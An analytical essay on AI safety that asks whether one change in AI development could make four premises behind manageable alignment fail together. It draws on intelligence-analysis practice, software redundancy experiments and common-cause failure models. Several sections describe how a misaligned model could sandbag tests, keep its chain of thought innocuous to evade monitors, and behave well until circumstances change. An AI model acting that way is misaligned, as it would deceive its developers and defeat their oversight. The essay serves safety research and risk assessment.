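# How a single change in AI development could break several alignment premises at once

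## Which premises does the case for manageable alignment rest on?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The main concern is misalignment, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They give the example of a model whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the model knows they are wrong. They use "knowing" loosely, to include a harmful bias the model picked up in training.

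The leading developers keep building stronger systems on the assumption that they can manage the alignment problem. That assumption depends on a few premises about how AI develops and how well people can test, monitor and train it. Each premise has some evidence behind it. But if one change in how companies build AI undermined several of them, safeguards that should back one another up would fail at the same time.

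### How a language model learns

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build them in stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pre-training gives the model wide knowledge and a strong tendency to write the way people do, but no reliable tendency to be helpful or honest.

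Much of the rest is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For earlier chatbots, the reward came from human judgements of their answers. Reasoning models, which became the leading models around the end of 2024, rely heavily on outcome-based training, which rewards the final result regardless of the steps that led to it. The reward might depend only on whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how the model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct answers.

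The chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. It can get back from the upper layers to the lower ones only through the token itself, which the model reads at the next step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. The design doesn't force this text to be intelligible, but they argue that it usually is, because pre-training gives the model a tendency to use words as people do. A person or a second model can then read the text and look for signs of misbehavior. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward have often revealed it by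 writing phrases like "Let's hack".

### Finding the assumptions that carry the weight

Intelligence analysts have a method for judgements like this one, where the conclusion sounds solid and the assumptions under it go unexamined. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, recalls that in 1941 American analysts assumed Japan would avoid all-out war, and that in 1973 the assumption was that Arab states lacked the coordination for a surprise attack. The first of its twelve techniques is the key-assumptions check. It has four steps:

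1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgement to stand.
3. Challenge each one. Why must it be true? Does it hold under all conditions? Might it have been true once and be less so now?
4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and work out what information would show one of them to be wrong.

The standard example of a key assumptions check is the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators first assumed that the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, splits this into five assumptions and grades each. Credible witnesses had reported the van, for instance, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper was a Black man who had an accomplice and used a blue Chevrolet,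 so at least three of the five assumptions were false.

Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996, promoted a closely related check called "linchpin analysis". Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, recalls in his introduction to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that MacEachin wanted blunter words than the academic ones, so "key variables" became drivers and hypotheses about the drivers became linchpins. A linchpin premise is an assumption whose failure would overturn the judgement that rests on it. In *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* (1995), Davis describes how analysts identify the drivers, state the linchpin premises about them, defend those premises with evidence, and say which developments would signal that a linchpin has become unreliable. If a policymaker insists on a bare prediction, Davis advises giving an "if, then"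 projection, so that the listener hears the premises along with the conclusion.

How much this helps is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improve analysis, though in a small sample, the papers that used them considered a broader range of outcomes. For AI, it also matters that the challenge step of the key-assumptions check examines premises one at a time, even though Davis asks analysts to attend to relationships among the drivers. An analyst could find each premise probable and never ask whether they would all fail together.

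The case for manageable alignment is roughly that developers, using methods like today's, can notice and correct dangerous misalignment before it does severe harm. Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, is a good test case because it openly lists its five assumptions. The first is that AI will not stop improving at the human level; if that is false, oversight gets easier. Two more are that powerful AI might arrive soon and that automated research might speed up progress. These are reasons to prepare early, and the plan would still work if progress were slow. The fourth assumption, that AI development stays within the current paradigm, matters more, since Shah and colleagues accept that a new paradigm would make many of their plans inappropriate. The fifth is that progress will be continuous.

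The second step of the check also asks for unstated premises, and here the plan's methods are more informative than its list. The plan has developers test models for dangerous abilities, monitor them in use, and train them on cases that cannot cover everything they will meet. Each of those practices needs something to be true that does not appear among the five assumptions. With continuity, that makes four linchpin premises:

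- Continuity premise: general AI capabilities grow without large jumps relative to computation, data and research effort.
- Elicitation premise: tests bring out what a model can do, even if it has reason to hide it.
- Monitorability premise: a model's misbehaviour shows in something overseers can inspect, such as its reasoning text, actions or internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output).
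- Generalization premise: behaviour that developers train and test in one setting carries over to longer, harder and higher-stakes settings.

### Continuity and learning by trial

If each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can apply a safety method, see where it fails, and fix it while the stakes are still tolerable. They can also limit their preparations to abilities that may appear within the next few rounds of scaling. For example, Shah and colleagues mention that developers could strengthen models' sealed environments before any model can copy itself out of one. Without this continuity, a developer would have to be ready for arbitrarily powerful systems at any moment, and they doubt that anyone could manage that.

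The premise of "approximate continuity" allows for surprising jumps in capability within three limits. Jumps must be "not too large", meaning that a model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. They must be "not too frequent", so that handling the few that occur remains manageable. They must also be "not too general", because a sudden gain in one narrow skill does limited damage while the model's other weaknesses still hold it back on real tasks.

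The plan measures continuity against inputs and makes no promise about calendar time. The difference is large, as a growth model that the plan takes from economics makes plain. Let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software and $I$ for research effort, and suppose

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ says how well extra effort pays, and $\beta$ says how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware $c$, so that $I = cA$. Substituting gives

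$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta + 1}$$

When $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the exponent exceeds 1 and growth is faster than exponential; in the idealised equation, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ that Shah and colleagues cite don't settle whether the ratio exceeds 1. For computer chess the estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the experiments that research also needs, which makes it too optimistic about growth, but it also holds hardware fixed, which makes it too pessimistic.

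Capabilities could advance rapidly within months and the continuity premise would still be true, because research effort had increased rapidly too. Developers would then have very little time to make use of that continuity. Shah and colleagues reply that AI would have to accelerate safety work as well. This is reasonable, but it makes the benefit of continuity in a fast period depend on having AI systems that people can trust with safety research.

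Shah and colleagues have decent evidence for the premise itself. Large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working hard to improve. On broad collections of AI tests, researchers have extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to make models fail, both came with roughly a tenfold increase in computation or more. An error of 20 points is still large for a safety argument. Many of the studies also kept the software and prompting around the model fixed. A better way of using a model that is already public could therefore give its users new abilities that no one had tested for safety.

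Google DeepMind does not appear to have revised the assumption since April 2025. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still direct readers to the plan as the best account of their team's overall vision. The company has revised its Frontier Safety Framework, but that is a separate document about identifying and mitigating severe risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the framework's third version, and their announcement includes an update from April 2026.

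### Elicitation and trust in tests

Developers often argue that a model is safe by showing what it cannot do. They give it tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as a cyberattack, and if it fails, they conclude that safeguards against that activity can wait. Schulz calls this an inability argument and says that developers have mostly relied on it so far. The argument works only if a model that fails the tasks lacks the ability. A model might also fail because the testers prompted it badly or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

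The same logic appears in company policy and now in law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes how Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. It adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Rules of this kind take effect once someone establishes that a model has reached a given level, mainly through tests. Shah and Farquhar report that their team also tests models for stealth and situational awareness, partly to find out whether a model could evade a monitor. This use is more delicate, because a model that hid these abilities during the tests would appear unable to evade a monitor when the danger that it could was greatest.

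Pure inability arguments are becoming harder to sustain as models improve. Schulz points to Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's output monitors for GPT-5, both prompted by concern about biological or chemical weapons. In the replacement Schulz proposes, the developer must first show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch the model reasoning about it. The elicitation premise still matters just as much with monitors in place, because the first step is another inability argument based on tests.

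### Monitorability and catching misbehaviour

If misbehaviour leaves a visible trace, developers can use a model they do not fully trust, because they can block the bad action, investigate it, and learn something about the model's dispositions. The chain of thought is currently the most informative trace. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls keeping it monitorable a core goal of its research programme. Shah and Farquhar count a tentative industry consensus on the importance of doing so among their team's main achievements.

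They are careful, though, to say only that their work has helped companies keep reasoning transparent for longer than they would have by default, which suggests they half expect that transparency to be lost. They say developers should prepare for this, and that their own team would then probably turn to AI control, a set of measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider and restrict what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also found that oversight of current models depends on properties that could change.

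The premise doesn't rest only on the chain of thought. Monitors can also watch a model's actions, and probes, which are small classifiers, can read its internal activations. Google DeepMind already uses probes against misuse in its products. Losing readable reasoning would therefore weaken the premise but not necessarily break it. How much of it would survive depends on whether actions and activations give enough warning by themselves. Korbak and colleagues say that further breakthroughs are needed to turn the study of model internals into reliable tools for overseeing agents.

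### Generalization and trust in training

Developers can train a model only on situations they can produce, but they then release it into others. Shah and colleagues note that overseers can give feedback only on actions that occur within the training distribution, the range of cases that training covers, and that good feedback is expensive even there. The model's behavior outside that range depends on the generalization premise. They propose widening the range by searching for cases that make the model fail, with monitoring as a backstop. They also describe how generalization could go wrong through goal misgeneralization, in which a model appears to pursue the intended goal until circumstances change, and then turns out to have been pursuing another one.

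A more ambitious form of the premise has since become central. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team used to avoid work on aligning current products, which seemed a poor analogy for future risks, but has changed course. They now think today's models are probably similar enough to future systems capable of greatly speeding up AI research that progress on the former has "a good chance of directly transferring" to the latter. This view relies on progress transferring across generations of models as well as across settings. It also supports the 2025 plan's long-run hope that aligned systems will help align their successors. If good behaviour in training failed to carry over to that work, the help would be unreliable when people would find it hardest to check.

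### Who accepts the premises

Google DeepMind's safety researchers are among those who consider alignment manageable under certain conditions. Shah and colleagues believe the benefits of highly capable AI outweigh its risks if developers take proper precautions, and they call the evidence for continuity "relatively robust". They leave superintelligence to future work. Shah and Farquhar also acknowledge a current weakness in that tests of alignment that would hold up against a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem very intractable.

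Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are more guarded. They recommend investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warn in the same paper that ordinary changes in training or design could make it unworkable.

*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the 2025 plan, strongly agrees with the plan's assumptions about human-level limits, timelines and acceleration, but calls its reliance on continuity "scary as all hell". Years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that returns on intelligence could compound until progress amounted to a sudden leap in calendar time. Shah and colleagues largely accept this, but deny that progress would be sudden relative to the research effort put in. Much of the disagreement over continuity is therefore about whether smooth progress per unit of research effort would give anyone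 enough warning when machines do the research.

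## In what ways can premises depend on one another?

The probability that several premises fail together depends on how their failures are related, as well as on how likely each one is to fail. Two failures are statistically independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Four kinds of dependence can make joint failure more likely than it would be if the failures were independent: a common cause, a cascade, shared evidence and deliberate exploitation. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies. For example, a second safeguard may protect against a cascade, but it does little about beliefs that all rest on the same few observations.

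### Common causes

A common cause is a single event or condition that makes several premises more likely to fail. One can test for a common cause by supposing that a specific event has happened and asking whether each premise is then more likely to fail, even if all the others hold.

The classic experiment on common causes comes from software. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If each program fails rarely and independently, two out of three will almost never fail on the same input. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where parts wear out at unrelated times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by NASA, cautions that the argument doesn't automatically carry over to software, where the faults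 are design mistakes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. However, versions written by one model would probably share that model's blind spots.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program already tested on several million.

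Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two cases.

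Some students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, the common cause is the problem itself, and keeping the programmers apart cannot remove it. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

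*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures occurred because the same inputs happened to trigger faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. This is the more relevant finding here because the four alignment premises concern very different things. Premises can likewise fail under the same conditions for different immediate reasons.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had never tested for independence, and that the NASA group had also rejected independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases per million and the average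 three-program vote on about 40, though the vote would have failed on about one if the programs had failed independently.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the failure of one premise causes another premise to fail or hides the other's failure. Two premises form a cascade if preventing the first failure would also have prevented the second or revealed it. If the two failures share only a common cause, preventing one does not make the other any less likely.

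Losing monitorability can hide a failure of the elicitation premise. Suppose a model is sandbagging on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If its chain of thought is readable, the testers may see it planning to give wrong answers and know that the low score isn't evidence of inability. If the model does that planning outside readable text, the testers get the same low score without the warning and may conclude that the model is harmless. The loss of monitorability didn't cause the sandbagging, and the elicitation premise may have been false for some time, but the testers can no longer tell.

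Conversely, trust in the monitor can depend on the tests. Schulz's safety case for monitoring begins with a test of inability, so a sandbagging model could undermine the argument for trusting the monitor. A developer who cites readable reasoning as grounds for trusting the tests, and the tests as grounds for trusting the monitor, has less assurance than the two arguments appear to give.

The usefulness of the continuity premise similarly depends on accurate tests of models' abilities. If tests understated those abilities for several generations of models, the abilities might have grown smoothly, but the first person to draw them out would see what looked like a sudden jump. The premise would still be strictly true, but developers would have lost the time to prepare, which was the main thing they wanted from it.

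### Shared evidence

Premises can depend on one another through shared evidence. When people believe several premises because of the same observations, their errors about those premises coincide. The dependence is between their beliefs, and it can exist even when the facts are unconnected. We can find it by setting aside one body of observations and counting how many premises lose most of their support.

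In a well-documented case, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no active programmes of any of the three kinds. Iraq could easily have had one kind of weapon without the others, yet the agencies were wrong about all three.

The assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes depended on common sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the agencies relied heavily on United Nations inspectors until 1998. After the inspectors left, the agencies did not have a single human source in Iraq collecting information on the weapons programmes. The inspectors' departure therefore weakened the evidence about every programme. But analysts expected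 Iraq to resume its work once the inspectors were gone, so they played down the added uncertainty.

The committee also identified a fault it called "layering", which means building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainties. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. That figure rested largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Someone reading only the estimate would not have known how much depended on the truck. Similarly, the claim that every key part of the biological programme was active rested mainly on reports of mobile production vans. Most of those reports came from one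 informant, code-named Curveball, who was handled by German intelligence.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, explains how weak reports came to support one another. The analysts received only generic descriptions of sources, and these could vary between reports from the same person, so they counted more independent sources than there were. Curveball's account of biological weapons appears to have led the analysts of the chemical programme to raise their own estimates and become more certain of them. Some officers who handled reports also thought that analysts could best validate a source by checking whether the information fitted everything else. This was circular, because a report that fitted the accepted picture made its source look reliable, which in turn strengthened the picture.

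Other countries' intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, believed much the same. Jervis takes this as evidence that political pressure did not produce the American error. Their agreement only weakly confirmed the estimate, however, because they interpreted Iraq's behaviour through similar assumptions. Jervis's earlier article, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), notes that the French president Jacques Chirac, one of the few doubters, remarked that intelligence services tend to "intoxicate each other".

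Jervis rejects the Senate committee's explanation, "group think", because the term properly describes small, close-knit groups, and people in relative isolation did much of the work. He also defends part of the reasoning. A government building one forbidden weapon is more likely to be building another, and several doubtful reports can together justify more confidence than any one of them. He thinks better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. The same approach seems right for shared evidence in general. Shared evidence is no reason to think a premise is false, but support for one premise should not count again, at full weight, as support for the next.

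Most of the direct evidence for the four alignment premises comes from a few generations of language models, built to similar designs by a handful of companies. Researchers have extrapolated these models' test scores, probed their abilities, read their reasoning and watched trained behaviour carry over to new tasks. If these models are a poor guide to later systems, people could be wrong about all four premises for the same reason, and more papers on the same models would not help much. Without the evidence from language models, continuity would still have some support from the history of other technologies, but readable reasoning would have almost none, because the case for it rests on how these particular models are built and trained.

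The Iraq case is also a warning to people who expect the premises to fail. Analysts attributed the lack of firm evidence to Iraqi concealment, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the result a "self-reinforcing premise". When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts discounted their findings. Anyone convinced that models are sandbagging could dismiss every low score in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to say before the test what result would persuade them that a model lacks the ability.

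### Deliberate exploitation

In deliberate exploitation, an intelligent adversary causes safeguards that would otherwise fail separately to fail together. This risk exists if anyone or anything that can influence the circumstances would gain from a joint failure and knows enough about the safeguards to cause one.

Statistical independence gives little protection against an attacker, because it describes what happens when inputs arrive by chance. Even if the 27 interceptor programs had been perfectly independent, about 126 of the million cases would still have defeated two or more of them. Random inputs would rarely hit those cases, but an attacker who found one could use it every time. An attacker needs to find an input on which all the safeguards fail, and a low rate of joint failure in ordinary use shows only that such inputs are rare.

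In AI, the adversary might be a person trying to misuse a model or a misaligned model itself. A model that recognised a test could deliberately perform badly on dangerous tasks, keep its written reasoning innocuous, and behave as trained until circumstances changed. Its developers might treat the low capability, innocuous reasoning and good conduct as three independent pieces of evidence of safety, even though one strategy had produced them all. The elicitation, monitorability and generalization premises would then fail together without sharing a technical fault.

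An adversary of this kind still faces limits, since there may be no joint weakness to exploit and it may know little about some of the safeguards. It also has to search without being detected, so an extra safeguard can help by catching failed attempts even if a perfect attack would get past it. How much this helps depends on the adversary's skill, so evidence from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones.

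### When dependence matters

Most dependence between premises can be ignored, because a common cause matters only if it is both likely enough and strong enough. A recession or a sharp change in chip prices, for example, might affect all four premises a little. If any dependence at all were alarming, no set of assumptions would ever be acceptable.

Suppose two premises each have a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that neither can fail unless a certain change occurs, that the change has a 20% chance of occurring, and that it then gives each premise an independent 50% chance of failing. Each premise still fails 10% of the time, but both fail 5% of the time. A change with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring can add at most one in a million to the probability that both fail, however destructive it is. A change that is certain to occur, but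 only raises each premise's independent chance of failing from 10% to 11%, raises the probability that both fail from 1% to about 1.2%.

The interceptor programs varied in the same way. Four programmers wrongly assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which is unreliable when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. But the overlooked 180-degree angle made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 cases where the second did.

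Nobody can measure the dependence between the alignment premises by running a million cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. Estimates for AI will have to come mostly from understanding how a particular change would affect each premise. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers already work this way, looking for specific common failure modes and altering the design to remove them. For the alignment premises, the obvious place to start is with changes that developers have commercial reasons to make, since those are the most likely to happen.

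## How far off is an estimate that treats the premises as independent?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would be enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all ten fail together about once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail at the same time, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection beyond the first.

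Most real sets of safeguards lie between those extremes, which are nine orders of magnitude apart. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Turning a finding like that into a probability requires a model of how the failures are linked, and the simplest such model has a single common cause.

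### One cause and four premises

All the inputs to the following example are invented. Nobody has measured them for AI, and the example only shows how the arithmetic behaves.

Suppose that a certain change in AI development has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, each of the four premises (continuity, elicitation, monitorability and generalization) has an 80% chance of failing. If it doesn't happen, each has a 5% chance. In either case the four then fail or hold independently of one another, so the example leaves out cascades. Write $q = 0.2$ for the chance of the change, $a = 0.8$ for a premise's chance of failing if the change happens, and $b = 0.05$ for its chance of failing otherwise. The overall chance that any one premise fails is

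$$qa + (1-q)b = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

An analyst who studied each premise separately, and got each one exactly right, would end up with four estimates of 20%. Treating them as independent, the analyst would put the chance that all four fail at $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or 0.16%. The correct calculation handles the two cases separately and adds them:

$$qa^4 + (1-q)b^4 = 0.2 \times 0.4096 + 0.8 \times 0.00000625 \approx 0.082$$

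The probability that all four premises fail together is therefore 8.2%, or about 1 in 12, rather than the 1 in 625 that independence would give. The analyst's estimate is off by a factor of 51 even though it is right about each premise separately. Nearly all of the 8.2% comes from the case in which the change happens, because without the change the chance of all four failing is only about six in a million.

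The same method gives the chance that all four hold:

$$q(1-a)^4 + (1-q)(1-b)^4 = 0.2 \times 0.0016 + 0.8 \times 0.8145 \approx 0.65$$

Under independence the figure would be $0.8^4$, or 41%. So the common cause makes it more likely that everything fails and also more likely that everything holds, at the expense of the mixed outcomes:

| Premises that fail | If independent | With the common cause |
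|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 65.2% |
| One | 41.0% | 14.2% |
| Two | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| Three | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| Four | 0.16% | 8.2% |

The average number of failures is 0.8 in both columns. The common cause does not add any failures. It only bunches them together.

Whether bunching helps or hurts a strategy depends on how many premises the strategy needs. A layered strategy might work as long as at least two of the four hold. Adding up the top three rows gives it a 97% chance of working under independence but 84% with the common cause, so it is six times as likely to fail as the independent estimate suggests. A strategy that needs all four premises is more likely to work than the independent estimate suggests, with a 65% chance under the common cause instead of 41%.

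Oddly, if the judgement that alignment is manageable requires all four premises to hold, dependence between them makes that judgement more likely to be right. But the amount of harm also depends on how many premises fail.

If harm were proportional to the number of failures, dependence would not change the expected harm, because the average number of failures is 0.8 either way. Dependence raises expected harm when each additional failure does more damage than the one before. That seems likely here, because each premise that still holds gives developers a way to find and fix the failure of another. For example, readable reasoning can expose sandbagging.

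### What one failure implies about the others

The common cause also changes what people should conclude when they see a premise fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the change has happened, given that one premise has failed, is the chance of the change and the failure together, divided by the overall chance of the failure:

$$\frac{qa}{0.20} = \frac{0.16}{0.20} = 0.8$$

A single failure therefore raises the probability of the change from 20% to 80%. The chance that a second premise fails is then

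$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.65$$

If the premises were independent, the chance would have stayed at 20%. Further failures add much less. After two failures the chance of a third is 79%, and after three the chance of a fourth is 80%. That is the limit, because each premise has a 20% chance of surviving even if the change has happened. Learning that one premise holds lowers the chance that another fails from 20% to about 9%. But this is hard to learn, because a premise that has not failed yet could still fail with the next generation of models. Its survival so far therefore justifies a smaller reduction.

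The 65% figure assumes that nobody knows why the first premise failed. If an investigation showed that the change had not happened and the failure had a local cause, such as badly written prompts in one set of tests, the chance of failure for each of the others would drop to 5%, a bigger shift than the first failure caused. If it showed that the change had happened, the chance would be 80%.

Statisticians often summarise dependence as a correlation, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together. Here the chance that two given premises both fail is $0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.13$, so the correlation between them is

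$$r = \frac{0.13 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

From this one can work out how many independent premises the four are worth. Score each premise 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds, and let $v$ be the variance of each score. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $v/n$. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger:

$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

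The effective number of premises is the number of independent ones whose average would vary this much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.5625} \approx 1.5$$

By this measure, four premises provide about as much diversification as one and a half independent ones. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, about 1.8, so even a hundred premises with this correlation would provide less diversification than two independent ones.

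### Difficulty as a hidden condition

The mathematics behind the example comes from research on N-version programming. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written in isolation should be expected to fail together. It appeared a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment.

They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose version would fail on it. Now pick two programmers at random. Their versions both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, since neither choice affects the other. Averaging over all the inputs that might arrive gives

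$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The squared average is the answer under independence. The variance is the correction, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to defeat a programmer. Isolating the programmers does nothing to reduce it.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions. In the example of the four premises, $\theta$ is 0.8 with probability 0.2 and 0.05 otherwise. The square of its average, which is the estimate under independence,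 is 0.04. The variance is 0.09, more than twice as large, and the two add up to the 0.13 found above.

The correction can be large even when the failure rate is low. In another of their examples, also with made-up numbers, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. On almost 99% of inputs no programmer goes wrong, and even on the hardest inputs only one in ten does. An engineer who assumed independence would commission five versions to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but it would actually take seventeen.

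*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper in the same line of research, describes Eckhardt and Lee's key idea as variation in the "difficulty" of the demands on a program. The obvious counterpart for the alignment premises is how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, models may have little motive to hide anything from testers, their misbehaviour may be clumsy enough to notice, and good habits from training may carry over widely. If it is hard, all three become doubtful at once. The estimate for each premise should be an average over these possibilities, so anyone very unsure how hard alignment is should also think the premises are strongly dependent.

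The analogy is limited because a program processes millions of inputs, some easy and some hard, while a particular generation of AI has only one level of alignment difficulty. The probabilities in the alignment case therefore describe people's uncertainty rather than a frequency. The arithmetic is the same, but if alignment turns out to be hard, there will be no long run of easy cases to make up for it.

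Difficulty also need not affect every premise equally. For two premises with different failure chances $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the identity becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. It is probably small for difficulty and the continuity premise, since capabilities could grow smoothly even if alignment is very hard. It can also be negative. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other, so that when one stops, the other runs under better conditions. Similarly, if AI models suddenly became more capable by writing out much more of their reasoning, that would strain the continuity premise but might make the models easier to monitor. Assuming independence would then overstate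 the chance of joint failure.

### Why adding backups stops helping

Engineers who assess safety equipment face the same problem, and they usually handle it with a simpler tool. The beta-factor model, which Rausand describes as the most common model of common-cause failure, splits the failure rate $\lambda$ of a component into an independent part and a shared part:

$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_c, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}$$

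The factor $\beta$ is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Equivalently, it is the probability, once a component has failed, that the failure is a shared one. The model assumes that a shared cause takes out every component in the group, while an independent cause takes out only one. If each of $n$ identical components fails with probability $Q$ when needed, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

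$$\beta Q + \bigl((1-\beta)Q\bigr)^n$$

Only the second term gets smaller as engineers add components. If each pump fails on 1% of demands and $\beta$ is 5%, two pumps both fail about once in 1,700 demands, three all fail about once in 2,000, and four also about once in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two pumps would fail together once in 10,000 demands and three once in a million. A third pump therefore helps very little, and a fourth almost not at all. Improving the system further means removing shared causes or adding a pump of a different design, on a different power supply, in a different room.

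Engineers mostly set $\beta$ by judgement and checklist, because shared failures are too rare to give good statistics. Rausand describes a checklist from the international standard IEC 61508, with about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a $\beta$ of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that connect them. Britain's nuclear industry uses a related method that scores a plant on eight factors.

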